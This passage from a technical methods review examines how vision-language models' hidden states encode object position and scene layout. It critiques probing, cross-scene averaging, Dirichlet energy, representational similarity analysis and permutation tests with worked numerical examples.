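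Averaging over frames also blurs position, though perhaps not enough to explain the result. If the camera swings steadily through a half circle around the scene, an object on the left of the first frame can end up on the right of the last one. Its average sideways offset is 2/π, or 64%, of its offset as seen from the middle of the arc. If the hidden states vary linearly with the offset, averaging would shrink the position signal by about a third. The unknown direction of the x-axis seems a bigger problem.

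The fitting may also be at fault. Dan chose the ridge penalty λ by cross-validation, whereas Wang and Gao fixed it at 1. A thousand scenes with five or six objects each give about 5,500 objects, and four fifths of these, about 4,400, are available for training at a time. A regression with about 4,000 weights can easily overfit 4,400 examples unless the penalty is strong. The negative R² also suggests overfitting, because a strong enough penalty would have kept the score close to 0. A score below 0 suggests that the probe learned a false pattern, but it doesn't show that the hidden states lack position.

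### Cross-scene averaging

To remove colour and shape, Wang and Gao assume that a hidden state is a sum:

h = a(o) + p(x) + ε.

Here a(o) depends only on the object's identity o, such as "red cube", p(x) depends only on its position x, and ε is everything else, including any interaction between identity and position.

The first step is to average the hidden states across scenes for each of the 24 combinations of colour and shape, such as red cubes. Since positions are random, the position part p(x) averages to roughly the same constant for every combination, and the noise shrinks. Each average therefore estimates the identity part, up to that constant.

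Next, a singular value decomposition of the 24 averages finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the averages each one accounts for. The first k of these become the columns of a matrix W. The last step removes the part of each hidden state that lies along them:

h̃ = h − WWᵀh.

For example, suppose a red cube has the two-dimensional hidden state (5, −1) when it is on the left and (5, 1) when it is on the right. The average is (5, 0), so the identity direction is (1, 0). Projecting out this direction leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), which differ only by position. If a blue sphere has the states (2, −1) and (2, 1), their average lies along the same direction, so they also become (0, −1) and (0, 1). Before the projection, the red cube on the left was closer to the red cube on the right (a distance of 2) than to the blue sphere on the left (a distance of 3). Afterwards, it has the same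 state as the blue sphere on the left.

Now suppose red cubes always stand on the right. Their only state is (5, 1), which is also their average, so the projection turns every red cube into (0, 0). The method has deleted position because it can't separate being a red cube from being on the right.

A milder imbalance can have the same effect. If red cubes are on the right three times out of four, their average is (5, 0.5), and if blue spheres are on the left three times out of four, their average is (2, −0.5). These averages point in different directions, so removing both directions removes the whole plane. With thousands of dimensions the loss would usually be partial, but it matters for photographs because many kinds of object have a usual place in them.

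Wang and Gao's generator avoids this problem by placing objects of every identity anywhere on the floor. Each identity appears about 230 times, so chance should leave its average position off-centre by only about 7% of the spread of positions. But the projection doesn't target size, because identity here means colour and shape, so size differences can remain in what Wang and Gao call the spatial subspace.

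They checked how the number of directions removed affects the result. Their measure is representational similarity analysis (RSA), a rank correlation between how similar objects' hidden states are and how close the objects are in the scene. With no directions removed, the correlation was 0.01.

| Directions removed | 4 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
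| Colour accuracy (chance 0.125) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The layout becomes visible as colour becomes unreadable, and removing anywhere from 16 to 32 directions gives much the same result. Since 24 averages can supply only 24 directions, some of the 32 must be arbitrary, and removing those makes little difference. A stricter control would be to remove the 23 directions with the most variance, regardless of what they encode. If RSA rose as much, the improvement wouldn't depend on having identified colour and shape.

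The projection can't add information. A linear probe with weights w on the new states gives the same predictions as one with weights w − WWᵀw on the original states. Overfitting could explain why RSA reaches 0.61 when the probe for x scored −0.09. Another possible explanation is that RSA uses only the distances between objects, which don't change if the x-axis points another way. The two results are compatible if the hidden states encode the layout relative to the camera. Wang and Gao describe the layout as allocentric, meaning independent of the viewer, but these results don't establish that.

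Wang and Gao build W differently when they later fine-tune the models. They train logistic regressions to recognise colour and shape, and remove the 9 to 11 directions that the classifiers' weights span. This blocks those classifiers, but the average states of red and blue objects may still differ along other directions that a new classifier could use, so the two versions of W need separate checks.

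### Spatial IDs at the name token

Kang and colleagues published a similar method a few months earlier, but applied it to name tokens. They pasted pairs of rendered objects onto random natural backgrounds, with each object in one cell of a 4 × 4 grid. They used 90 pairs, four sizes and 16 × 15 arrangements, for a total of 86,400 images. For a word such as "thermometer", they averaged the name token's hidden state over all 16 cells, then subtracted this average from the state for each cell. The difference is the object's spatial ID for that cell, and averaging these IDs over objects gives a universal spatial ID.

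Every object appears equally often in every cell, so its position averages out by design, whereas Wang and Gao rely on chance for this. Subtraction also preserves more than projection does. Suppose the red cube's states were (4.8, −1) and (5.2, 1), so that position affected the first number slightly. Subtracting the average would leave (−0.2, −1) and (0.2, 1), while removing the direction (1, 0) would leave only (0, −1) and (0, 1). However, subtraction requires an average for each object.

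Kang and colleagues extracted spatial IDs from 11 models. The IDs at middle layers form an approximate grid when plotted along a horizontal and a vertical axis, arranged like the cells they came from. IDs cluster by cell even when they come from objects of different sizes or from a question that doesn't ask about space ("Is there an x or y in the image?"). In some models, however, the horizontal and vertical axes are highly correlated, which suggests that these models partly confuse the two directions.

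The IDs seem to be copies of picture position. In three models, a linear map with three components predicts them from the models' position codes with an R² of 0.85 to 0.90. However, Kang and colleagues measured this on the same cells they used to fit the map. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the words "above" and "behind" map to nearly the same place on the ID grid, as do "below" and "front". Removing an object's identity therefore does not separate its height in the picture from its depth.

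Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, use subtraction on both image tokens and name tokens. Their scenes contain 36 types of object, all flat coloured shapes on a white background. They subtract the average state for each type, such as red circles, then average what remains for each location, such as "left" or "middle". The resulting vectors predicted objects' locations well on held-out scenes in three models, while vectors made from shuffled location labels did much worse.

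The researchers also took the difference between the "right" and "left" vectors as an axis. Projecting the difference between two objects' name-token states onto this axis usually gave the correct relation, while projecting it onto perpendicular axes gave results close to chance. The method also worked when a written description replaced the picture, including in the text-only language models from which the VLMs were built. Language models may therefore have a way to attach locations to names before any training on images.

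### Do answers follow colour?

To find out whether the dominance of colour affects answers, Wang and Gao rendered 50 scenes, each in its original form and in two altered versions. In one, they shuffled the colours so that every object got a different object's colour but stayed where it was. In the other, they shuffled the positions and kept the colours. They asked roughly nine questions per scene, worded identically across versions, and counted how often the answer differed from the one given for the original.

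| Question | Answers changed by colour swap | Answers changed by position swap |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 41.0% | 48.6% |
| Is one object left of, right of, in front of or behind another? | 3.5% | 7.3% |

Wang and Gao reason that a model relying on position would never change its answer after a colour swap, since nothing has moved. They conclude from the 41.0% figure that the model fails to separate where an object is from what it looks like.

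The questions name objects by colour, which causes a problem. Suppose four objects are in a line: a magenta cube at 0, a purple sphere at 1, a cyan cube at 3 and a green sphere at 7. The purple sphere is closer to the magenta cube than the cyan cube is. If the two cubes exchange colours and the two spheres do the same, the magenta cube is at 3, the cyan cube at 0 and the purple sphere at 7. The cyan cube is now the closer one, so even a model with perfect knowledge of the layout would change its answer.

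The question would often no longer have a correct answer. If magenta moves from a cube to a sphere, there may be no magenta cube left. With three shapes chosen at random, a colour ends up on an object of the right shape about a third of the time. If the names are treated as independent, all three objects in a distance question would still exist in only about one case in 27. Most of the 41.0% may therefore come from questions about objects that aren't there.

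The position swaps are hard to interpret too. Shuffling positions should change the correct answer to a distance question about half the time, so a perfect model would change roughly as many answers as this model did (48.6%). But so would a model that picked one of the two objects at random. The correct answers to left/right and front/behind questions should also change about half the time, yet the model changed only 7.3% of its answers. This is better evidence of a failure than the colour result, because it suggests that the model gives nearly the same answer wherever the objects are.

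It's also unclear whether these rates describe the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The appendix labels the model "lam0", a name it uses elsewhere for a version fine-tuned on the synthetic questions.

Renaming the objects in the question after each colour swap would fix the main flaw. The question would then be about the same three objects in the same places, so any change of answer would be a mistake. Another option is to use names that don't depend on colour. Kang and colleagues did this in a control for their transplant experiment, where they recoloured photographs and asked about kinds of objects, such as dogs and cats. They divided the effect of transplanting hidden states by the effect of the recolouring itself, and the ratio ranged from about −20 to 20. Ratios that extreme suggest the divisor was close to zero, which would mean that recolouring barely affected the left/right answers.

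Position swaps are more informative when they always reverse the correct answer. Song and colleagues exchange the two objects in a left/right or above/below question and give credit only if the model answers both versions correctly. Random guessing would then score about 25%, and always giving the same answer would score zero. On controlled photographs of object pairs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B answered 88.9% of the original questions correctly but got both versions right for only 78.3%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 94.3% and 88.5%.

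## Graph-based measures of whether hidden states preserve scene layout

Wang and Gao also use the Dirichlet energy, which measures whether objects that stand close together in a single scene have similar hidden states. Unlike a linear probe, it needs neither training scenes nor a coordinate to predict.

### Building the energy

Each object becomes a node in a graph, and an edge joins every pair of objects. The weight of the edge between objects i and j is

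Wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2τ²),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are their positions in the scene. The weight is close to 1 for objects that almost touch and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth τ controls how quickly it falls. Wang and Gao set τ separately for each scene, to half the median distance between its objects.

The energy adds up, over all pairs, the weight times the squared difference between the two hidden states:

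E = Σ Wᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

A large difference between neighbours therefore adds a lot to the energy, while the same difference between distant objects adds almost nothing.

For example, three objects might lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3. The distances between them are 1, 2 and 3, so τ, half the median distance, is 1. If each hidden state is a single number, the states 0, 1 and 3 match the positions exactly, while the states 3, 0 and 1 are the same numbers assigned to the wrong objects.

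| Pair | Weight | Squared difference, states 0, 1, 3 | Squared difference, states 3, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects at 0 and 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 9 |
| Objects at 1 and 3 | 0.135 | 4 | 1 |
| Objects at 0 and 3 | 0.011 | 9 | 4 |
| **Energy** | | **1.248** | **5.639** |

The scrambled states have 4.5 times the energy, mostly because the two closest objects now have the most different states.

A matrix form of the energy is useful for working out which states would minimise it. Let H be the matrix with one row per object, containing its hidden state. Let D be a diagonal matrix that holds each object's total edge weight. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W, and the energy is

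E = tr(HᵀLH).

In the example, the first row of L is 0.618, −0.607, −0.011. *Laplacian Eigenmaps for Dimensionality Reduction and Data Representation* (Belkin and Niyogi, 2003) derives this form by expanding the squares. Each object's squared state appears once for each of its edges, which gives the entries of D, and the products of two objects' states give the entries of W. The trace sums the results over the dimensions of the hidden state.

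### Why the raw energy misleads

If every object has the same hidden state, the energy is zero, its lowest possible value, even though the states contain no information about the layout. The energy also depends on the scale of the states. Doubling the states in the example to 0, 2 and 6 raises the energy from 1.248 to 4.991, although the layout is as clear as before. Since every layer adds to a running sum, hidden states can be much longer vectors at one layer than at another, and a plot of raw energy over layers may mostly show differences in vector length.

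Dividing by a measure of overall spread solves both problems. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) divide by the unweighted sum of squared differences over all pairs. This sum is 14 for both sets of states in the example, so the scores are 0.089 and 0.403. Doubling the states leaves the scores unchanged, and identical states give an undefined score (0/0) instead of a perfect one. Wang and Gao's Dirichlet ratio divides by the average energy after random reassignments of states to objects.

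Neither division removes the influence of colour. Suppose the middle object is blue and the outer two are red, and a second dimension of the hidden state is 10 for blue and 0 for red. This adds 74.2 to both energies, so scrambling the positions now raises the energy by only 6%, from 75.4 to 79.8. Wang and Gao therefore also compute the energy after projecting out colour and shape.

### Word graphs in text-only models

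Wang and Gao took the measure from research on text-only language models. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They generated a random walk on the grid, in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the walk but not the grid, and had it continue the walk. To calculate the energy, they gave pairs of words adjacent on the grid a weight of 1 and all other pairs a weight of 0. They averaged each word's hidden state over its recent appearances.

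The energy fell as the walk grew longer, reaching its minimum shortly before the model began to assign much more probability to valid next words. At layer 26 of 32, a plot of the words' states along their first two principal components (the two directions in which they varied most) looked like the grid. The energy never reached zero, and standardising the states, which rules out collapse, gave similar but noisier curves.

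In another test, Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled order around a ring. The first two principal components still reflected the usual order of the week. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, and the energy fell only along those two. This resembles the problem with colour in scenes, where the layout can lie in directions that account for little of the total variation.

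The graph can also describe relations that aren't spatial. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that Dirichlet energy fell during training as a small model learned analogies between two sets of invented entities. In pretrained language models, it fell from layer to layer. Dirichlet energy can therefore fall across layers even in models that don't process scenes.

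### Low energy without a usable map

Park and colleagues suggest that the model infers the graph and then uses it to predict the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one. Some attention heads copy information from the previous word into the current one, so each word's average state includes a little of all its neighbours' states. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and this single step was enough to produce a grid in the plot.

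Experiments on Llama support this account. Switching off the 32 heads that attend most strongly to the previous word broke up the grid. Switching off 32 induction heads, which look up what followed a word earlier in the text, cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left intact the grid that was supposed to explain that accuracy. Arditi acknowledges that mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, since the heads that copy from the previous word are active from the start.

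Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) give a more general theory in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. If attention repeatedly averages over related words, differences between neighbours fade faster than gradual changes across the whole graph, so the energy falls without reaching zero. Their proof assumes a particular attention pattern, which they report accounts for more than 70% of attention connections in real models.

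There is also evidence that the layout affects predictions. Park and colleagues changed the first two principal components of a word's hidden state to match those of another word on a ring. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the change. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. They took the average difference between the hidden states for the two graphs and added a multiple of it while the model was following a ring. This moved its predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. They conclude that copying and inference about the graph operate together. But their vector distinguishes one graph from the other, so its effect is weak evidence that the model uses the positions of individual words.

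The models seem to have trouble using the layout afterwards, whatever role it plays during the walk. Lepori and colleagues, who call the learned layouts largely "inert", reproduced the main finding in three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model. Accuracy was poor when the model had to continue, in its reply, a walk given in the user's message, although the energy was about as low as when the model continued the walk directly. The models also struggled with rules such as "move two steps down the grid", with accuracy of about 40% on a 4 × 4 grid. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle.

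A similar by-product could lower the energy in a VLM. Objects that are close together in the scene are often close together in the picture, and attention may mix information between nearby image tokens. If two objects both cover part of the same token's cell, that token's hidden state enters both objects' averages and makes them more similar. Wang and Gao leave out cells that an object barely covers, which should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it.

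### What minimising the energy would produce

Belkin and Niyogi start from a simpler problem, which is to give each node one number so that neighbours get similar numbers. Giving every node the same number has zero energy, so they exclude that solution and fix the overall spread. The best remaining solution is an eigenvector of the Laplacian, the one with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The next eigenvector is the best solution that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A Laplacian eigenmap uses the first few of these eigenvectors as coordinates for the nodes. (Belkin and Niyogi solve Lz = λDz, which gives well-connected nodes more influence. Wang and Gao, like Park and colleagues, solve Lz = λz.)

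These coordinates generally differ from the true positions. For the objects at 0, 1 and 3, the lowest-energy states with the same overall spread as the true positions are 0, 0.30 and 2.78. Their energy is 0.975, compared with 1.248 for an exact copy, because the first two are closer together. Belkin and Niyogi note this tendency to emphasise clusters and consider it useful for some purposes. In a study of layout, though, a layer with lower energy doesn't always have a more faithful map.

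Wang and Gao's theorem extends this result to complete hidden states. Any matrix H breaks down into patterns u₁, u₂, … over the objects, each with a singular value σₖ that gives its strength. The energy is then

E = Σₖ σₖ² (uₖᵀLuₖ).

The theorem requires the first few singular values to stay above fixed limits, ε₁ > ε₂ > … > 0, so the states can't collapse to a point. Each then settles at its limit, because a larger value would raise the energy, and the remaining singular values become zero. The strongest pattern takes the form with the lowest energy, the second strongest takes the next lowest, and so on. Once the average state is subtracted, the principal components are exactly the Laplacian eigenvectors. Park and colleagues had already proved almost the same theorem for graphs with weights of 0 and 1.

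A second theorem connects the eigenvectors to coordinates. As more objects spread evenly through a unit cube and τ shrinks slowly enough that each object keeps gaining neighbours, the first three non-constant eigenvectors approach cos(πx), cos(πy) and cos(πz). Each cosine changes steadily from one wall to the opposite one, so it preserves the order of objects along its axis.

The cosine doesn't preserve distances. Moving from x = 0 to 0.1 changes cos(πx) by 0.05, while moving from 0.5 to 0.6 changes it by 0.31. If a reference object is at 0.25 and two others are at 0 and 0.45, the object at 0.45 is closer to the reference, but after the cosine the object at 0 is closer (a difference of 0.29 against 0.55). A linear readout could therefore answer questions about left and right correctly but get some about relative distance wrong, even when the energy is at its theoretical minimum. The three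 cosines also have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation of them has equally low energy, and a principal component may not match a single axis.

Wang and Gao's scenes are far from this limit. None has more than 12 objects and some may have as few as three, but the proof needs at least five to recover three coordinates. Half the median distance is roughly a quarter of the floor's width, so τ isn't small. The objects also rest on a flat floor. For a square floor, the third eigenvector approaches cos(πx)cos(πy), which mixes the two floor coordinates and contains no information about height.

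The theorem also describes an ideal minimum and doesn't show that any trained model is near it. Wang and Gao argue that language training supplies the lower limits on the singular values, because a model with identical states for everything couldn't predict words. That is a good reason to expect the states to vary, but much of the variation may be unrelated to layout.

On the word graphs, the strongest directions in real models resemble the ideal ones. Park and colleagues compared the first two principal components with the corresponding eigenvectors and found cosines of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 for a ring, and 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice.

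Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured the energy over all directions, divided by a spread that weights each word by its number of neighbours. On a ring of 16 words, states arranged in a perfect circle would score 0.08, and unrelated random states would score about 1.07. One round of Arditi's mixing would lower the random states' score to about 0.40. Llama scored 0.785 early in the walk and 0.828 late in the walk, when the ring was clearly visible in the plot. The rise is small enough to be chance, but both scores are much closer to that of random states than to that of a perfect circle. A plot of two components can show an almost perfect ring even when the energy is high, because the energy also includes the thousands of directions that the plot leaves out.

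### Representational similarity analysis

RSA, the rank correlation that reached 0.61 after Wang and Gao removed colour and shape, also works on pairs of objects within a scene. Wang and Gao measure the similarity of two hidden states with the cosine,

sᵢⱼ = hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖),

and closeness with the same weight Wᵢⱼ as in the energy. They rank the pairs by each measure, and the score for a scene is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is

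RSA = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A score of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and unrelated rankings average 0. In a scene with three objects there are only three pairs, so without ties the score can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Averages over many scenes are therefore essential.

Changing the bandwidth τ has no effect on RSA, because the order of the weights stays the same, but it strongly affects the energy. In the three-object example, the scrambled states have 8.9 times the energy of the ordered ones at τ = 0.5, 4.5 times at τ = 1 and only 1.2 times at τ = 3. As τ becomes very large, all the weights approach 1 and the two energies become equal. When τ is very small, only the closest pair counts. Even at τ = 0.5, the weight between the second and third objects is 400 times smaller than that between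 the first and second, so the third object's state could change a lot with little effect on the energy.

RSA is sensitive to a different choice, the measure of similarity. Suppose three objects have hidden states (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3), where the second number is the object's position. The cosines are 0.71 for the first and second objects, 0.89 for the second and third, and 0.32 for the first and third. The RSA score is only 0.5 because the second and third objects have the highest cosine, although the first and second are closest. Ranking the pairs by the Euclidean distance between their states gives a score of 1. Cosines would also give 1 if the first number were 10 for every object. Adding the same vector to every state can therefore change an RSA score based on cosines, but it does not affect distances or the energy. Lepori and colleagues avoid this problem by correlating Euclidean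 distances between hidden states with the number of steps between words on the grid.

RSA can also reveal a missing coordinate when the energy does not. For four objects at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and with τ set to 1, the energy divided by the total squared difference is 0.487 whether the hidden states copy both coordinates or only the left-right one. Losing the other coordinate lowers RSA with Euclidean distances from 1 to 0.5, and a linear probe for that coordinate would do no better than guessing the average.

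The measures also respond differently to other changes in the hidden states:

| Change | Energy divided by total squared difference | RSA with Euclidean distances | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states double | Same | Same | Same after refitting |
| The layout turns by a different angle in each scene | Same | Same | Fails |
| Large colour differences appear | Moves towards chance | Moves towards 0 | Same, given enough training data |

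None of these measures can show on its own whether hidden states encode the layout of the scene or only the objects' positions in the picture. For example, if the earlier level camera, 1.5 metres above the floor with a focal length of 600 pixels, views four objects straight ahead at depths of 3, 4, 6 and 12 metres, they meet the floor 300, 225, 150 and 75 pixels below the horizon. Hidden states that encoded only these pixel heights would have an RSA of 0.77 with the true distances between the objects on the floor. Wang and Gao's 0.61 comes from a moving camera and uses cosines, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the same calculation on the objects' average picture positions in their frames would show how much of the 0.61 could be explained by picture position alone.

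## Permutation tests and what each kind of shuffling rules out

We can judge whether the energy of 1.248 in the three-object example is low only by comparing it with other energies. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the scene's hidden states among its objects at random and recalculates the energy each time. These energies form the permutation null, the distribution we would expect if the hidden states were unrelated to the objects' positions.

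### From shuffles to a p-value

With objects at 0, 1 and 3 and the states 0, 1 and 3, there are only six possible assignments:

| States of the objects at 0, 1 and 3 | Energy |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 (actual) | 1.248 |
| 1, 0, 3 | 1.869 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2.661 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 3.655 |
| 3, 0, 1 | 5.639 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 6.011 |

The average energy under random assignment is 3.514. The Dirichlet ratio, which is the actual energy divided by this average, is 0.355 here. Random assignment gives a ratio of 1 on average.

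The p-value is the share of assignments with an energy at least as low as the actual one. Only the actual assignment qualifies here, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. The states are a perfect copy of the positions, yet the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and no set of states could do better with three objects. The lowest possible p-value falls quickly with more objects, since four objects have 24 assignments and eight have 40,320, but symmetry can raise it. If four objects stand at the corners of a square, eight of the 24 assignments merely rotate or reflect the layout and leave the energy unchanged, so p can't fall below 1/3.

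For larger scenes, researchers draw N random shuffles instead of listing every assignment. If b of them have an energy at least as low as the actual one, then

p = (b + 1)/(N + 1).

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the actual assignment as one of the possible assignments. Without them, a test with few shuffles could report a p-value of zero. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. Running more shuffles doesn't help if the scene has too few objects. In the three-object scene, about a sixth of the shuffles restore the original assignment, so b would be around 167 out of 1,000 and p would stay near 0.17.

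### The shuffled average has a formula

Finding the average doesn't actually require any shuffling. A random assignment is equally likely to put any two states on any two objects. The expected squared difference is therefore the same for every pair of objects, namely the total squared difference S divided by the number of pairs. Adding up the weighted differences gives

average shuffled energy = W̄ × S,

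where W̄ is the mean edge weight. In the example, W̄ is 0.251 and S is 14, and their product is 3.514, as before.

The Dirichlet ratio is the energy divided by the total squared difference (0.089 in the example), divided again by the mean weight. Wang and Gao divide by the shuffled average when they compare layers, but only by the total squared difference when they turn the energy into a penalty for fine-tuning. Within one scene the mean weight is the same at every layer, so the two curves have the same shape.

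The shuffles do show how widely the ratio varies. In the example, the six ratios run from 0.355 to 1.711, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so a ratio of 0.5 from a single scene of this kind would mean very little.

### Wang and Gao's layer curve

Wang and Gao calculated the ratio at each decoder layer for 400 of their synthetic scenes, with 1,000 shuffles per scene. The ratio was lowest in the middle layers. They then fine-tuned only the layers around the minimum: 13 to 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 14 to 22 in InternVL3-8B and 17 to 25 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. All three bands are nine layers wide, which suggests they took four layers on each side of a central one and did not measure where the dip ends.

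The dip became sharper after they projected out colour and shape. The earlier version of the three-object example, with one blue object and two red ones, shows why we would expect this. With the blue object in the middle, colour raises the ratio from 0.355 to 1.40. If the blue object is equally often at 0, 1 and 3, the average ratio over scenes is 0.96, which is close to chance even though the position code hasn't changed.

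That makes a dip harder to interpret. The ratio can fall because a layer represents the layout better, or because the layer contains less variation in colour, shape or other features unrelated to position. Removing colour and shape rules out much of the second explanation, although differences in size remain. The projection also has to be refitted at every layer, because one fitted only at layer 17 would work best there and could by itself deepen the dip at that layer. Wang and Gao define a separate projection for each layer in their formulas, but for fine-tuning they fitted a single one at the central layer.

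To choose a layer of the same Qwen model for a later experiment, Wang and Gao used ridge regression to predict objects' coordinates in new scenes. The predictions were best at layer 12, which is just outside the band and five layers before its centre. This probe and the ratio may favour different layers because only the probe requires position to lie along the same directions in every scene. It's also possible that both curves are nearly flat between layers 12 and 17 and that their peaks differ by chance.

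Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *LAYERSCOPE*, compared several other geometric measures with task performance at the layers of seven video and multimodal models. No measure consistently predicted performance. The best one for classification and clustering, which estimates how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use, still did not reliably find the best layer. They did not test the Dirichlet ratio, but their scoring method would suit it. They subtract the performance at the layer a measure picks from the performance at the best layer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that would be the probe's score at layer 12 minus its score at layer 17, and a small difference would mean that the disagreement hardly matters.

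### What a ratio below 1 leaves open

A ratio well below 1, over enough scenes, rules out the explanation that hidden states are distributed among the objects without regard to the objects' positions. It doesn't rule out any explanation in which nearby objects have similar states but the model has no map of the scene.

The most obvious of these is the picture. Suppose a layer encodes only the pixel heights of the four objects in the earlier RSA example, which are at depths of 3, 4, 6 and 12 metres. With τ again at half the median distance, the Dirichlet ratio is 0.48. No reassignment of the pixel heights to the objects has a lower energy, and only the exact reversal ties with the actual assignment. A layer that only copies the picture therefore gets the best possible result on the permutation test.

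Shuffling also destroys the similarity between objects that share image tokens, so the test counts that similarity as evidence of layout. Leaving out pairs of objects that share a cell would be a simple check.

### Stricter nulls

A better test shuffles less. It keeps the alternative explanation intact and breaks only the link in question.

As in the matched control for depth probes, a researcher could swap hidden states only between objects that appear in about the same place in the picture, such as the cube on a table and the more distant spot on the floor from the earlier example. This keeps the relation between states and picture height the same but pairs each state with the other object's depth. If these swaps usually raise the energy, the states contain information about depth that picture height doesn't explain.

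Flat-floor scenes again offer few useful pairs. Wang and Gao's camera moves and changes height, but each of their scenes has only a few objects, all on the floor. They would probably have to match objects across scenes by their paths through all 16 frames.

Another approach works with distances between objects instead of the objects themselves. It uses three sets of pairwise distances, between hidden states (H), in the scene (S) and in the picture (P). The partial correlation

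r(HS·P) = (r(HS) − r(HP) r(SP)) / √((1 − r(HP)²)(1 − r(SP)²))

estimates how closely hidden-state distance follows scene distance once picture distance is taken into account. Suppose hidden-state distance has a correlation of 0.61 with scene distance and 0.70 with picture distance, and the latter two have a correlation of 0.77 with each other. The partial correlation is then only 0.16. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the objects, not the pairs, because all the pairs that include one object change together when its state changes. (Statisticians call this a partial Mantel test.)

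This approach has two problems. First, shuffling the objects' states also breaks their link with the picture, which the null should preserve, so the p-value is only approximate. Second, the formula removes only a linear relation with picture distance. On a flat floor, depth is inversely proportional to picture height, so hidden states that encode a curved function of picture height could leave a remainder that resembles depth. Dan's ridge regression on pixel measurements had much the same problem. Matching on picture position avoids both problems when the scenes allow it.

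### Scenes as units

The limit of 1/6 for a three-object scene disappears when there are many scenes. With ten such scenes, the probability that the actual assignment has the lowest energy in every one by chance is 1 in 6¹⁰, or about 1 in 60 million. In practice, a researcher would shuffle the objects within every scene, average the ratios over the scenes, and repeat to get a null distribution for the average.

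The relevant sample size is the number of scenes, not of objects or pairs, for the same reason that probe studies split their data by scene. Wang and Gao rendered each scene with four different camera paths and used two of them for probing and training, but two videos of the same layout aren't independent samples.

With enough scenes, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. For 400 scenes like the three-object example, the average ratio has a standard error of about 0.026 under the null. An average of 0.95 would be significant at the 5% level even though it is close to chance, so the size of the ratio is more informative than its p-value.

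### Choosing the best of 28 layers

A curve over layers involves one test per layer, and people report the lowest point. If none of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 layers contained information about the layout, and the tests were independent at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. Real layers aren't independent, because each adds to the running sum it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. The true probability therefore lies somewhere between 5% and 76%.

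The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/28, or 0.0018. A test with 1,000 shuffles has just enough to produce a p-value that low. A less strict correction applies each shuffle to all 28 layers and records the lowest of the 28 ratios. Repeating this gives the null distribution of the lowest ratio, which the researcher compares with the actual lowest ratio. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between layers, so the correction is no stricter than necessary.

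This still shows only that some layer does better than chance. Every layer may well do so, including layer 0, if the hidden states inherit picture position from the vision encoder. To claim that layer 17 is special, a researcher has to compare it with other layers. The researcher can resample the scenes with replacement, redraw the curve each time, and count how often the minimum falls at layer 17 and at layer 12. Another option is to choose the layer on some scenes and measure it on others, much as Yang and colleagues chose their probe layers on training questions. Wang and Gao's curve used 400 of their 1,000 scenes, so 600 would be available for such a check.

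### Shuffling the model's own input

In all these tests, the shuffling happens after the model has finished running. Other researchers intervene on the model by shuffling what it processes and checking whether its answers change.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B after the projector, before they reached the language model. Accuracy fell by 0.85 percentage points on VQAv2 and 2.74 on GQA, two sets of general questions about photographs. It fell by 0.2 points on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, and by 0.33 on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, which includes questions about where objects are.

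Shuffling the image tokens doesn't remove all of LLaVA's information about position, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores position. The vision encoder has already used each patch's position to compute its token, and the token keeps its vector when it moves to another place in the sequence. The shuffle therefore tests whether the language model relies on token order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that the vectors carry the layout, including the vectors of background tokens. Transplanting whole strips of image tokens, background included, reversed the answers of three models, while transplanting only the objects' tokens did not.

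The questions matter too, since the names of the objects can give away the answer. LLaVA-1.5 scored only about 57% on CV-Bench before any shuffling, so it may have made little correct use of position that shuffling could disrupt. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that shuffling the tokens did lower accuracy sharply on a synthetic benchmark without such shortcuts.

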